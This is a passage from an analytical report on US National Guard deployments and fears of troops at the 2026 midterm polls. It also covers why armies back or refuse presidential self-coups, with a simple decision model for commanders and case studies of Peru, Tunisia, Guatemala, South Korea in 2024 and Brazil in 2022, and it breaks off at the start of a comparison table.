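Opposition to the deployments extends beyond Democrats' allies in local disputes. In *New Governors Should End National Guard Deployment in DC*, the retired rear admiral James McPherson (2026) argues to incoming governors of both parties that soldiers lack the training for routine policing, and that long deployments leave their states less prepared for disasters. Florida's Army Guard commander has warned that competing demands may have weakened his force's readiness for the next emergency.

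### The threat to use the Insurrection Act in Minneapolis

In January 2026, a few weeks after the Supreme Court's Illinois ruling, Trump threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act in Minneapolis during a large federal immigration operation. The ruling had made section 12406 much harder to use, and invoking the act would have given Trump the legal authority he had failed to identify in Illinois.

The threat fits Kavanaugh's warning that blocking one legal route might lead a president to try a more powerful one. Carrying it out could have made refusal harder to defend than in Los Angeles, because section 252 lets the president judge whether its conditions are met.

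Trump had still not carried out the threat by the midterms, though he continued to mention the act. His reasons for holding back are unclear. The episode is weak evidence about what the military would have done, because he issued no proclamation that a general could have refused.

Retired officers have since tried to make such a proclamation harder to justify. Mike Smith, a retired Navy rear admiral, advises mayors facing unrest to hold daily press conferences saying that the police and courts are still working (Lonsdorf, in *Ex-national security officials work with locals on worst-case scenarios for midterms*). These statements would give judges and the public a competing account of the facts, and might give a commander a reason to ask more questions before deploying, but they would not take away the president's legal power.

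### The 2026 midterms

The possibility of troops at the polls caused much of the alarm before the elections on 3 November 2026. When a reporter asked Trump in May whether he would send the Guard or immigration agents to polling places, he said he would do "anything necessary" to ensure "honest elections", according to MTPR's *There's growing concern that Trump may deploy the National Guard* (2026). He sidestepped a similar question in the week before the vote. Finkelstein and Fissell (2026) note in *What Might “Cheating” in an Election Look Like* that he had also said he regretted not using the Army to seize voting machines after the 2020 election.

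Other officials were more reassuring. The White House had called fears about troops at the polls "baseless conspiracy theories", and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, said such a deployment "will not happen" (Daily Kos' *Trump regrets not calling up troops after the 2020 election*). General Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said there were no plans to send troops to polling places (AP's *US military has no plans to send troops to the polls* (2026)).

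Caine's statement was useful but gave less assurance than many voters wanted. "No plans" described the military's preparations in August and left open what it would do if the president gave an order in November. Army leaders had gone further in December 2020, when they said that the military had no role in deciding an election. The chairman is also outside the chain of command. In March, Democratic senators had questioned General Gregory Guillot, the head of Northern Command, whose answer mattered more in practice because he would have commanded the federal troops.

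Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force major general and military lawyer, worried that courts would act too slowly if soldiers frightened voters away from the polls. Courts had eventually ended the Los Angeles deployment, but a ruling issued after the polls close would come too late for those people to vote. "There's no do-over," he said. Lepper thought Trump might cite disruption at polling places and an executive order declaring the left-wing antifa movement a terrorist organization to justify invoking the Insurrection Act. The election law scholar Justin Levitt was "pretty sure none of this is going to happen", but still thought the preparations were worthwhile.

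In Washington on 8 October, a resident filmed what he said were three Guard members standing in front of a ballot drop box outside a Metro station. He said they left a few minutes after he began filming. The city's Board of Elections asked the Guard to limit where it posted troops near voting locations, according to Common Dreams' *‘Affront to Democracy’*. Nobody has shown that the soldiers meant to intimidate voters, and they may only have been guarding the station. But voters could not have known why the soldiers were there, which is a problem with routine military patrols during an election.

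Several states used their own Guards on election day. In Washington state, about 100 members in civilian clothes were due to watch drop boxes in seven counties that had accepted the governor's offer. UA.News' *National Guard to assist with US midterm elections in seven states* reports that Iowa, Colorado and North Carolina used Guard members mainly for cybersecurity. Such missions are fairly ordinary, and at least 15 states ran them in 2024. Around election day, a Guard spokesperson repeated that the military had no plans to send federal or federalized troops to polling places (Emarat Al Youm, 2026).

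The administration does not appear to have sent federal troops to polling places. The most publicized disputes after the election were about certification, ballots and the troops already in Washington. Levitt expected the election to stay normal, partly because of public mobilization. Mobilization may have helped, but the administration would have behaved in much the same way if it had never meant to send troops.

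Civilian agencies could also do much of what people feared from soldiers. Soldiers' refusal to seize ballots would not stop a government that can use civilian agents to do it. In January 2026 the FBI seized ballots and other 2020 election records in Fulton County, Georgia. The Justice Department planned to send about 1,000 monitors for the midterms and said they would be unarmed and would not interfere with voting, according to The Korea Times' *How Trump could interfere in US midterm elections*. The Homeland Security secretary said immigration agents might serve warrants at polling places.

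### Who limited the deployments

Courts were the main check on the deployments. Their rulings blocked the Portland and Chicago deployments and removed the last troops from Los Angeles. This depended on governors suing and the administration complying with the rulings. In Memphis, the governor cooperated with the president, so opponents had to rely on state law. In Washington, D.C., the appeals court has so far allowed the deployment to continue.

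No refusal by officers or troops is known to have stopped any of the five deployments, though there were objections. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the federal troops in Los Angeles, testified at the trial before Judge Breyer that he had raised concerns about using Guard members in an immigration operation at MacArthur Park. He said Gregory Bovino, a senior Border Patrol official, responded by questioning his loyalty to the country. The operation later went ahead with Guard members present. Sherman's account suggests that even advice properly given to a mission's planners could lead others to doubt an officer's allegiance.

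In 2025, two Illinois Guard members who were running for public office told CBS News that they would refuse to deploy against people in Chicago. They were stating an intention, and the courts blocked the deployment before most of the Illinois troops could face that choice. The two are also unrepresentative, because candidates have more to gain than ordinary sergeants from announcing a refusal on television.

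Other reports from the ranks are about morale or discipline. McPherson asked soldiers in Washington about their mission and found none who were certain what it was or when they would go home. Police have arrested one Georgia Guard member for pointing a gun at a colleague and another Guard member for carrying an unauthorized firearm. These reports give reason to question how well the government is running the deployment, but soldiers who are bored, confused or badly behaved can still carry out every order.

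## Why armies back or refuse a president's self-coup

No American president is known to have ordered troops to close Congress or keep him in office, so most of the evidence on how armies respond to such orders comes from other countries. Researchers have counted self-coups several times, but they disagree about how many there have been and how often they succeed.

### Counting self-coups

The most familiar figure is 148 self-coup attempts between 1946 and early 2021, 38 of them in democracies. It comes from a Washington Post article of 5 January 2021. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combines eight datasets with his own research and reaches a similar total, 147 between 1950 and 2022. But he lists another 90 incidents that did not fully meet his criteria, so a looser definition could raise the total by more than half. He writes that scholars do not even agree on where and when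 self-coups have happened. *Incumbent takeovers* covers leaders' expansions of power more broadly and counts 495 between 1918 and 2019.

Success rates vary widely. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who helped create the Colpus dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that elected leaders had attempted 46 self-coups since 1945 and that more than four in five had succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. In *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) found that only two of seven attempts in presidential democracies succeeded, compared with both attempts in parliamentary democracies and 18 of 21 under dictatorships.

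Part of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of a self-coup. Around 40 per cent of Chin and Wright's cases involve undermining an election or keeping its winner out of office, which a leader can sometimes do without soldiers. Pion-Berlin and colleagues require the leader to coerce another branch of government. Their definition is better suited to studying refusal, but their seven cases are far too few to give a reliable success rate.

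All these counts also miss presidents who gave up before starting. Suppose twenty presidents want to close parliament, and twelve drop the idea after their generals privately refuse to help. Eight go ahead and seven succeed. A dataset of attempts would omit the twelve refusals that worked best and show a success rate of 88 per cent, although only 35 per cent of the presidents who wanted to close parliament did so.

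*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* describes the same problem in research on ordinary coups, where plotters tend to act only if they expect to win. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois partly corrects it by recording conspiracies separately. They make up 281 of its 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026. But researchers can count a conspiracy only if someone exposes it, and a general who privately talks a president out of a self-coup has good reasons to keep quiet.

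### Nine attempts in democracies

Pion-Berlin and his co-authors compare nine self-coup attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic and conclude that success depends on military backing. The army supported the leader in Pakistan in 1958, Uruguay in 1973, Peru in 1992 and El Salvador in 2020, and the first three attempts succeeded. It did not support the leader in Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001, Ecuador in 2005, the Gambia in 2016 or the United States in 2021, and all five attempts failed.

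The pattern is striking for such a small sample, but it does not show that the army's choice caused each result. In Ecuador and the Gambia, the army may have deserted a president who had already lost. Lucio Gutiérrez of Ecuador tried to remove the entire Supreme Court, and Congress voted to depose him. The army withdrew its support and escorted him out of the palace only after he refused to leave. Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia rejected his election defeat and gave way after neighbouring states sent in troops.

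El Salvador shows that an army's support may not be enough. President Nayib Bukele entered the legislature with about fifty armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a security loan, and gave legislators a week to comply. He backed down when the Supreme Court ruled against him a few days later. He got much further after his party won a large legislative majority in an election. In May 2021 the party's legislators voted to remove the judges of the court's constitutional chamber.

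The American case is the weakest evidence of the nine. Pion-Berlin and colleagues say that Trump came closest to ordering the armed forces to help when he told his acting defence secretary to do whatever was necessary to protect the demonstrators. They argue that the comparison is still fair because US democracy had declined, and that the Lafayette Square episode had put commanders on their guard.

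Chin and Wright are more cautious about the army's role. They write that overt military support helps but is "not always decisive", and that most failures happen when both military and party elites defect. Large protests can make officers nervous enough to defect, and foreign condemnation can add to the pressure.

### The commander's bet

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups that draws on interviews with participants in Ghana, argues that most officers in a coup want to avoid fighting other soldiers or ending up on the losing side. Each therefore tries to guess what the others will do and do the same. Economists call this a coordination problem, and it helps explain why officers defect together. Plotters often seize a radio station early to make their victory seem inevitable. A president attempting a self-coup usually controls the state broadcaster already, and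 soldiers are used to obeying him.

A simple model shows how this affects a commander whom the president has told to close parliament. Let q be his estimate of the chance that the self-coup will succeed. His choice has four possible results:

| | Self-coup succeeds | Self-coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| **He obeys** | Gains R, such as a promotion | Loses P, such as years in prison |
| **He refuses** | Loses Q, such as his career or freedom | Gains S, such as public respect |

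Obeying is worth qR − (1 − q)P to him on average, and refusing is worth −qQ + (1 − q)S. He obeys when

q > (P + S) / (P + S + R + Q)

Suppose R = 2, Q = 6, P = 8 and S = 2. The threshold is 10/18, or about 0.56. If he puts the chance of success at 0.6, obeying is worth −2.0 and refusing is worth −2.8, so he obeys. At 0.5, obeying is worth −3 and refusing −2, so he refuses. In both cases he expects to lose whichever he chooses, so he would much prefer not to face the choice at all.

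The president and his opponents can both change these stakes:

| Change | New value | Threshold for obeying |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 0.56 |
| **President offers a more attractive promotion** | R = 8 | 0.42 |
| **President offers a believable amnesty** | P = 2 | 0.33 |
| **Court ruling makes a long sentence more likely** | P = 14 | 0.67 |
| **Obeying would mean shooting civilians** | R = −2 | 0.71 |

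An amnesty offers little protection if the president falls. Chin and Wright found only one leader who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, and he had to agree to early elections in which he would not stand.

Events during the night can also change q. Suppose the commander starts at 0.7, and then the legislature manages to meet and votes to reject the president's decree. If he thinks such a vote is one and a half times as likely in a self-coup that will fail as in one that will succeed, q falls to about 0.61, and he still obeys. Next he hears that a neighbouring brigade has refused to move. If he thinks that is twice as likely in a self-coup that will fail, q falls to about 0.44 and he refuses too, which gives the next commander a reason to refuse.

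A court ruling can make prison more likely for a commander who obeys, and it can suggest that other officials will resist. Broadcasting the ruling can matter even if the commander already knows the order is illegal, because he may still expect his colleagues to obey. Once a judge has called the order illegal on national television, the commander knows that his colleagues have heard it too, and that they know he has.

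Commanders can also wait. Suppose the commander loses 1 point by staying in barracks, whoever wins, because both sides will think him unreliable. With the original stakes, he obeys only if q is above 0.7, refuses openly only if it is below 0.375, and waits at any value in between. His waiting helps parliament if the president needs his troops to close it, but helps the president if other soldiers have already done so.

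So far this commander is an opportunist, but the model can include a moral objection by subtracting an amount, m, from the value of obeying. The threshold becomes (P + S + m) / (P + S + R + Q). If m is 4, he obeys only if he thinks the chance of success is above 0.78. If m is greater than 8, he refuses even if he is certain that the president will win. The size of m would depend partly on how officers see their role, which Harig thinks scholars must know before judging their behaviour.

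### Conscripts against generals in France

In April 1961 General Maurice Challe and three other retired generals seized Algiers with the help of paratroopers, hoping to keep Algeria French. Although this was a military revolt against a president rather than a self-coup, it shows how a broadcast can weaken soldiers' obedience to rebel commanders. At first, many officers in Algeria neither joined the revolt nor opposed it. On the evening of 23 April, President de Gaulle appeared on television in uniform and forbade French soldiers to obey the generals.

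Conscripts in Algeria heard the speech on transistor radios and knew that conscripts in other units had heard it too. Some refused to leave their barracks, and others ignored instructions or sabotaged vehicles. A colonel sympathetic to the revolt could no longer assume that his battalion would follow him. The revolt collapsed within about three days, and Challe surrendered.

The conscripts also had less at stake than their officers. Many were waiting to go home and did not need a promotion from a new regime, so R was probably close to zero for them. Their refusal could still cripple a unit because the officers needed them to drive, guard and carry supplies.

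However, they had the lawful president on their side. In a self-coup, the president uses the radio to tell soldiers to obey, and his opponents have to find another way to reach the soldiers.

### Peru in 1992 and Tunisia in 2021

Fujimori's party held few seats in Peru's Congress, which resisted when he demanded that it approve decrees giving him extraordinary powers to fight terrorism. On the night of 5 April 1992, he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganizing the courts. Tanks surrounded the congressional building, soldiers kept members out, and the military command publicly supported him.

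The army had its own reasons to go along with the self-coup. It was fighting the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, and many officers wanted fewer restrictions on how they fought. Polls after the announcement showed that a large majority of Peruvians approved. Commanders therefore had good reason to expect that the self-coup would succeed and benefit the army, and that they would not have to fire on large crowds. In November, General Jaime Salinas Sedó and others planned to remove Fujimori, but the government discovered the plot and arrested them. By then the self-coup had lasted seven months, and other officers had much less reason to think it would fail.

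In Tunisia, President Kais Saied suspended parliament on 25 July 2021, dismissed the prime minister and announced he was taking over executive power. Soldiers surrounded the parliament building and turned away its speaker. Many Tunisians were angry about the economy, the pandemic and their politicians, and crowds celebrated in the streets.

Saied had more legal cover than Fujimori. He relied on Article 80 of Tunisia's constitution, which gave the president exceptional powers in an emergency. But the article also required parliament to remain in session, so he could not lawfully use it to suspend parliament. After thirty days, legislators could ask the Constitutional Court whether the emergency still existed, but there was no court to ask because politicians had never agreed on its members. Generals could therefore cite Article 80 if they obeyed Saied, but had no authoritative ruling to cite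 if they refused.

Saied later dissolved parliament and wrote a new constitution. Chin and Wright noted that he remained in power more than three years after the self-coup. The soldiers who locked the parliament building in July may have thought they were enforcing a one-month suspension, and each later step required less of them than the first.

### Guatemala in 1993 and Peru in 2022

President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala was under investigation for corruption and feared impeachment. On 25 May 1993 he dissolved Congress and the highest courts, much as Fujimori had done a year earlier. The army went along with him at first. Pion-Berlin and his co-authors classify it as refusing to support him, which describes the end of the crisis better than its beginning.

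The Constitutional Court, which Serrano had tried to dissolve, declared his decree void. Journalists defied censorship, and business leaders joined unions and civic groups in opposing him. The United States suspended aid and threatened Guatemala's trade privileges, which worried exporters. On 1 June the military leadership told Serrano he had to leave office. The vice president tried to take over, but the court ruled him ineligible, and Congress chose the country's human rights ombudsman as president.

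This looks a lot like the middle range of the model, where commanders wait. The army acquiesced for a week, but Serrano could not establish a working government, and each day of open opposition made him less likely to succeed.

Pedro Castillo's attempted self-coup in Peru lasted only hours. On 7 December 2022, shortly before Congress was due to vote on impeaching him, he announced that he was dissolving it and would rule by decree. Ministers resigned, including some who said they had not known about the plan. In a joint statement, the armed forces and police noted that the constitution allowed him to dissolve Congress only if it had twice denied confidence to his cabinet, and said they would not support unconstitutional acts. Congress removed him that afternoon, and police arrested him before he could reach the Mexican embassy.

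In the two Peruvian cases, the presidents gave very similar orders. Both dissolutions were plainly unconstitutional, so the law alone cannot explain why the army backed Fujimori and refused Castillo. Congress was also very unpopular in 2022, more so than Castillo. But Castillo had no prior agreement with the commanders, and even his cabinet deserted him. Fujimori had support from the army and the public before most officers had to choose.

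A commander in 2022 also knew that Fujimori and his army chief had both gone to prison for crimes other than the self-coup after the regime fell. That may have made P seem larger, though nobody can show that the generals were thinking about it.

### Which causes matter most

Legality seems to matter mainly when someone can rule on it quickly and publicly. Guatemala's court ruled this way against Serrano, and El Salvador's did the same against a president backed by soldiers. In Tunisia, the text of the constitution supported parliament, but no court existed to enforce it. Fujimori closed Peru's constitutional tribunal along with Congress. A president planning a self-coup therefore has reason to disable the courts first, and judges have reason to publish a ruling even if he claims to have dismissed them.

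Military interests help explain why Peru's army backed the president's self-coup in 1992 better than they explain why Guatemala's army turned against one in 1993. Both armies were fighting insurgents and could have welcomed a president with fewer legislative restraints, yet Guatemala's commanders abandoned theirs within a week. Desch expects an army under threat from society to support a civilian dictatorship, which can explain why the commanders went along at first but not why they changed sides.

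Foreign pressure may be one reason armies refuse to back a self-coup. It worked quickly in Guatemala, where business leaders feared losing access to the American market. The United States also suspended aid to Peru in 1992, but Fujimori survived by agreeing to elect a new congress, which his supporters then controlled. In the Gambia, foreign soldiers were much harder to ignore than a suspension of aid. Castillo fell before any foreign government had time to impose sanctions. Goldsmith's preliminary analysis suggests that countries receiving more economic aid after a self-coup are less likely to hold competitive elections. Aid may help new autocrats survive, or donors may give more to countries whose prospects were already worse.

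Public opinion affects both whether an officer thinks refusing is right and what he expects to happen if he obeys. If most people support the president, refusing can look like the army overriding them. If they protest against him in large numbers, the officer can expect orders to shoot, which gives him more reason to refuse. The successful self-coups in Peru and Tunisia fit this pattern well. But the crowds officers see are not a representative sample of the public, and a divided country can produce large crowds on both sides.

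The theory that armies back a self-coup when they expect it to succeed fits all these cases, but that is partly a reason to doubt it. Nobody measured commanders' expectations at the time, and it is easy to decide afterwards that an army refused because the president was going to lose. The theory is also incomplete. Commanders' expectations depend mostly on what other commanders will do, so the theory does not explain why the first one refuses.

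In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter made a related point about riots that also applies to armies. Suppose one of five commanders will refuse whatever the others do, the second will refuse if one colleague already has, the third needs two, the fourth three and the fifth four. All five end up refusing. But if the first is replaced by an officer who also needs one colleague to refuse first, nobody refuses, even though the other four commanders are the same.

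Law, professional ethics, the military's institutional interests and public anger probably matter most by influencing the first few people to refuse. Those who refuse later may be motivated more by self-preservation. A president who can identify and replace the officer who would refuse first does not need to persuade the others.

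## South Korea in 2024 and Brazil in 2022

Courts in South Korea and Brazil have questioned senior officers under oath about a president's attempt to rule by force, so these two attempts are better documented than most self-coups. However, many of the witnesses were trying to avoid prison, which may have shaped their testimony. Some officers helped to stop each attempt and others helped to carry it out, although people often cite both as cases in which soldiers saved democracy. In Seoul, the outcome also depended a good deal on flight approvals and barricaded doors.

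### The night of 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, faced an opposition majority in South Korea's National Assembly that was cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but it does not let him suspend the Assembly, which can end martial law by a majority vote of its 300 members. To keep martial law in force, Yoon therefore had to stop the members from meeting.

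An appeals court found that Yoon had earlier sent drones into North Korea to provoke a response he could use as a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). At about 17:00 on 3 December, the army's Special Warfare Command put several units on alert. Members of one unit, the elite 707th Special Mission Group, heard only that the situation with North Korea was serious.

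**22:00 to 23:00.** Yoon told a group of ministers of his decision in a meeting that lasted about five minutes, then declared martial law on television at 22:27. Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun warned commanders by video link that he would punish disobedience. He also gave Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung, head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, a list of politicians to arrest. Hong Jang-won, deputy director of the intelligence service, testified that Yoon called him at 22:53 and told him to help with the arrests.

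Between 23:00 and midnight, police closed the Assembly's gates, and legislators climbed the fences. At 23:25 General Park An-su, the army chief of staff and now martial law commander, issued a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's. The first helicopters carrying special forces reached the grounds at about 23:50.

Soldiers broke windows and entered the main building at about 00:36. Staff piled furniture against the doors of the chamber and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. The session opened at 00:48. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who led the Special Warfare Command, has said that Yoon called him at around that time and told him to break down the door and drag the legislators out. Prosecutors say that Yoon gave Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo of the Capital Defense Command a similar order and told him to shoot if necessary.

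At 01:02 all 190 legislators present voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. Four minutes later, soldiers cut the power to part of the basement. The troops began to withdraw at 01:11, but prosecutors allege that Yoon told Lee to keep going because he could declare martial law two or three more times. When Kim told him that about 500 soldiers had gone to the Assembly, Yoon complained that he should have sent 1,000. He announced at 04:27 that he would lift martial law, and the cabinet approved this three minutes later.

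Kim later testified that he had wanted troops to bring out "agents", meaning soldiers, and that commanders had misheard this as a similar Korean word for legislators. The Constitutional Court did not accept this and found that Yoon himself had told the Special Warfare Command and others to "break down the door and pull out those inside", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*.

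### Refusing, stalling and arriving late

Few people openly refused an order that night. Hong declined to help with the arrests, and Yoon dismissed him. The national police commissioner, Cho Ji-ho, said he ignored a request from Yeo to track the politicians' phones because it was illegal without a warrant. But Cho also followed a more damaging order and had police block the Assembly. A court later sentenced him to 12 years in prison, Just Security reports.

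The clearest military refusals came from the middle ranks. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he told Lee Jin-woo his men could not remove legislators, and that he stopped reinforcements from crossing a bridge to the Assembly. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, a special forces battalion commander, testified that he was also ordered to remove legislators and did not pass the order to his soldiers.

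Kwak is harder to classify. He sent the troops, then by his own account decided that dragging legislators out was illegal and told his men not to enter the chamber. He also said he had forbidden officers to issue live ammunition to individual soldiers. One of his brigade commanders, Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun, confirmed the ammunition order but also said he had received orders to remove the legislators by breaking doors or cutting the electricity. Kwak first told his story publicly on 6 December, when he already had strong reasons to present himself as a resister. Prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection anyway.

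Minimal compliance was more common than refusal. Some soldiers from the counterintelligence command were supposed to seize servers from the election commission, which Yoon suspected of hiding fraud. The command's lawyers had objected. On the way to a commission building in Suwon, the soldiers drove slowly and stopped at rest areas, and some went to a convenience store to eat noodles. An opposition legislator reported that Brigadier General Kim Dae-woo hit a major who questioned the orders and forced him onto a bus. At the Assembly, many soldiers were deliberately slow, and a few bowed in apology to the crowd as they left.

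The most valuable delay, in approving helicopter flights, may have had little to do with conscience. From 22:48 the special forces repeatedly asked the Capital Defense Command to let their helicopters cross restricted airspace. Officers refused because nobody would explain the purpose of the flights, and approval came only at 23:31. The first helicopters then took about 19 minutes to arrive. With immediate approval, they could have landed shortly after 23:00, when many legislators were probably still on their way. The defence ministry later decorated Cho Sung-hyun and the colonel who had withheld approval. But the colonel was also following ordinary procedure, and a similar insistence on approvals had kept soldiers from helping Congress in Washington in January 2021.

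The attempt also failed because Yoon ordered the chamber emptied too late, between about 00:40 and 00:50, which left the soldiers at most 22 minutes to get past the barricades before the vote. Reinforcements were still on the road. It is impossible to say whether they would have dragged legislators out, because they never got the chance. OPB's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) calls the attempt poorly planned. If Yoon had closed the building before going on television, he would have tested his soldiers much harder.

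The Constitutional Court removed Yoon on 4 April 2025. All eight justices agreed, according to the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. The court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and "the passive performance of duties by military and police forces". Yoon had argued that martial law did no harm because it ended so quickly, but the court answered that he could not take credit for other people's reluctance. The justices did not say how much the soldiers' passivity contributed, or how much of it was deliberate. When Amnesty International USA welcomed Yoon's conviction ten months later, it praised the courts and citizen resistance. That seems a little ungenerous to Colonel Cho, but closer to the truth than saying that the army refused as a body.

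### The Korean trials

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The presiding judge, Ji Gwi-yeon, found that Yoon meant "to paralyze the assembly for a considerable period", according to JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Ex-South Korean President Yoon gets life sentence for insurrection* reports that the decision to send troops to the Assembly was key to the verdict. Declaring martial law was not enough to convict him. Kim Yong-hyun was sentenced to 30 years in prison.

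The insurrection verdict is under appeal, and the Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and Yoon maintains that he only wanted to warn the opposition. In a separate case, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in July 2026 for offences that included denying ministers their right to deliberate and using his security service to resist arrest (Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence* reports that he had also told an army commander to delete records from secure military phones. On 4 December 2026 the High Court cut Yoon's sentence in the drone case from 30 years to 23, and Yeo's from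 15 to 10 (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026)).

The most instructive verdicts for other officers came on 27 August 2026, when a Seoul court sentenced field commanders who had obeyed orders. Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026) lists the results. Kim Hyun-tae, who had flown his troops to the Assembly and directed the blockade there, got 12 years. Lee Sang-hyun, the brigade commander, got 10 years, and Kim Dae-woo, the general accused of hitting the major, got five. The court acquitted two other officers. Park Heon-su, who ran the defence ministry's investigators, faced charges over the arrest operation, but the judges were not satisfied that he had actively directed it or meant to disable the Assembly. Ko Dong-hui had helped secure the election commission's server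 room, but the judges doubted that he knew the purpose was to undermine the constitution.

These judges therefore treated what an officer knew as crucial. An appeals court reasoned similarly about the former justice minister, Park Sung-jae. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports that the court reduced his 25-year sentence but found that a man with his career must have known that martial law was unconstitutional.

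This is fair to soldiers who were deceived, but it gives an officer who wants to obey safely a reason not to ask what an order is for, since he could be convicted for obeying it once he knew. The verdicts at least make it much harder for a commander standing inside a legislature to plead ignorance.

South Korea also changed its law in July 2025, when the Assembly barred the security forces from obstructing its members and from entering its building without the Speaker's approval. Legislators have separately proposed giving soldiers an explicit right to refuse unlawful orders. The July change may prove more useful to a captain ordered into the building, because he can check whether the Speaker has approved his entry. In 2024 he would have had to judge whether the country faced an emergency comparable to war, a question that took the Constitutional Court four months to decide.

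### Brazil's commanders leave together in 2021

Jair Bolsonaro, a retired army captain who admired Brazil's military dictatorship of 1964 to 1985, became president in 2019. He gave military personnel an unprecedented number of civilian posts, protected their pensions and expected their public support. By March 2021 he was fighting state governors over pandemic restrictions and calling the army "my Army". Officers told reporters that he had asked his defence minister, General Fernando Azevedo e Silva, to have the armed forces press Congress for emergency powers, and that Azevedo had refused. Azevedo also refused to dismiss the army commander, General Edson Pujol, whom Bolsonaro wanted to support him publicly.

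Bolsonaro dismissed Azevedo on 29 March. The commanders of the army, navy and air force decided to leave with him, and the new defence minister, General Walter Braga Netto, dismissed them at a meeting the next day. It was the first time since the return of democracy in 1985 that all three had left together without a change of government.

Their departure showed the public that Bolsonaro was trying to use the armed forces, but it also let him appoint three replacements in 2021. He chose them largely by seniority to calm the dispute. General Paulo Sérgio Nogueira took over the army, Admiral Almir Garnier the navy and Brigadier Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior the air force. By December 2022 Nogueira had become defence minister, and General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes commanded the army. Nogueira presented Bolsonaro's plan to the other two men appointed in 2021. Baptista Júnior rejected it,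 while Garnier, the court found, supported it.

### The drafts of December 2022

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva narrowly beat Bolsonaro in the election of 30 October 2022. Bolsonaro's party challenged the result, and the electoral court rejected the challenge in November. Lula was due to take office on 1 January.

According to Freire Gomes, Bolsonaro called him, Garnier and Nogueira to the presidential residence on 7 December, where an aide read out the grounds for an emergency decree. The options discussed included a military operation to keep order and two forms of emergency rule in Brazil's constitution, a "state of defence" and a "state of siege". Bolsonaro's aide-de-camp, Mauro Cid, who made a plea deal, said an earlier draft had provided for arresting Supreme Court justices.

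On 14 December Nogueira showed the three service commanders a revised draft at the defence ministry. Baptista testified that he asked whether it meant the elected president would not take office. When Nogueira did not answer, Baptista said he would not even accept the document, and left. Freire Gomes also refused to support it.

Baptista also testified that Garnier had told Bolsonaro the navy's troops were at his disposal, and that Freire Gomes had calmly told Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Baptista and Freire Gomes agree that they both refused, but Freire Gomes denied threatening arrest and said he had warned Bolsonaro that he could face legal consequences. Freire Gomes was also more cautious about Garnier in court than he had been with the police, saying it was not for him to interpret what the admiral had meant.

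Bolsonaro told the Supreme Court in June 2025 that, after losing at the electoral court, he had discussed constitutional options with the commanders and then dropped the idea. He denied planning a coup, and Garnier denied offering troops. Bolsonaro's lawyers argued that he had signed nothing and ordered nobody to move, so there was no attempt to punish. This argument has some merit because Brazil's constitution provides for a state of siege, but a president needs approval from Congress to impose one, and losing an election is not among the grounds.

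A five-judge panel of the court convicted Bolsonaro and seven others by four votes to one on 11 September 2025. It sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months, Braga Netto to 26 years, Garnier to 24 and Nogueira to 19. Justice Luiz Fux dissented, arguing that the court lacked jurisdiction and that Bolsonaro's actions amounted at most to preparation. The majority relied on laws that punish attempts to overthrow a government, and treated the meetings with the commanders as part of a longer campaign. The convictions became final that November. Congress voted in December 2025 to shorten sentences for these crimes, so the officers may serve much less time than the panel imposed.

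### Officers who joined in

Other officers were prepared to go much further. Mario Fernandes, a general working in the presidency, wrote a plan to kill Lula, his running mate and the Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes. He admitted writing it but described it as private thoughts he had typed up. On 15 December, the day after the air force chief walked out of the defence ministry, soldiers trained in special operations followed Moraes in Brasília before abandoning the plan. The court later convicted Fernandes and several of the special forces officers. Prosecutors also alleged that another general, Estevam Theophilo, had agreed to lead the troops if Bolsonaro signed the decree, but the court acquitted him for lack of evidence.

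Braga Netto sent messages insulting Freire Gomes and encouraging attacks on Baptista as a traitor. These messages are some of the best evidence that the two men had refused, because they date from December 2022, before anyone could gain by saying so in court.

Freire Gomes and Baptista both refused to join the plan, but neither acted entirely well. After the election, Bolsonaro's supporters camped outside army bases and called for the military to intervene. On 11 November, both men and the third commander signed a statement that defended peaceful protest and criticized public officials for restricting it. The army let the camps stay. The two men also didn't publicly disclose the draft decree at the time, and their accounts became public after the police questioned them in 2024. Their private refusal was enough to keep the army out of the plan, but the plotters could still look for other generals.

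On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, people who had been camping outside army headquarters to demand a coup joined a crowd that stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Although the army had refused to join a coup in December, soldiers kept the police from clearing the camp that night, which delayed arrests there until morning. Lula dismissed the new army commander two weeks later.

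### Comparing the two attempts

The table separates what documents and testimony show from what observers have to infer.

| Factor | South Korea | Brazil | Evidence that it mattered |
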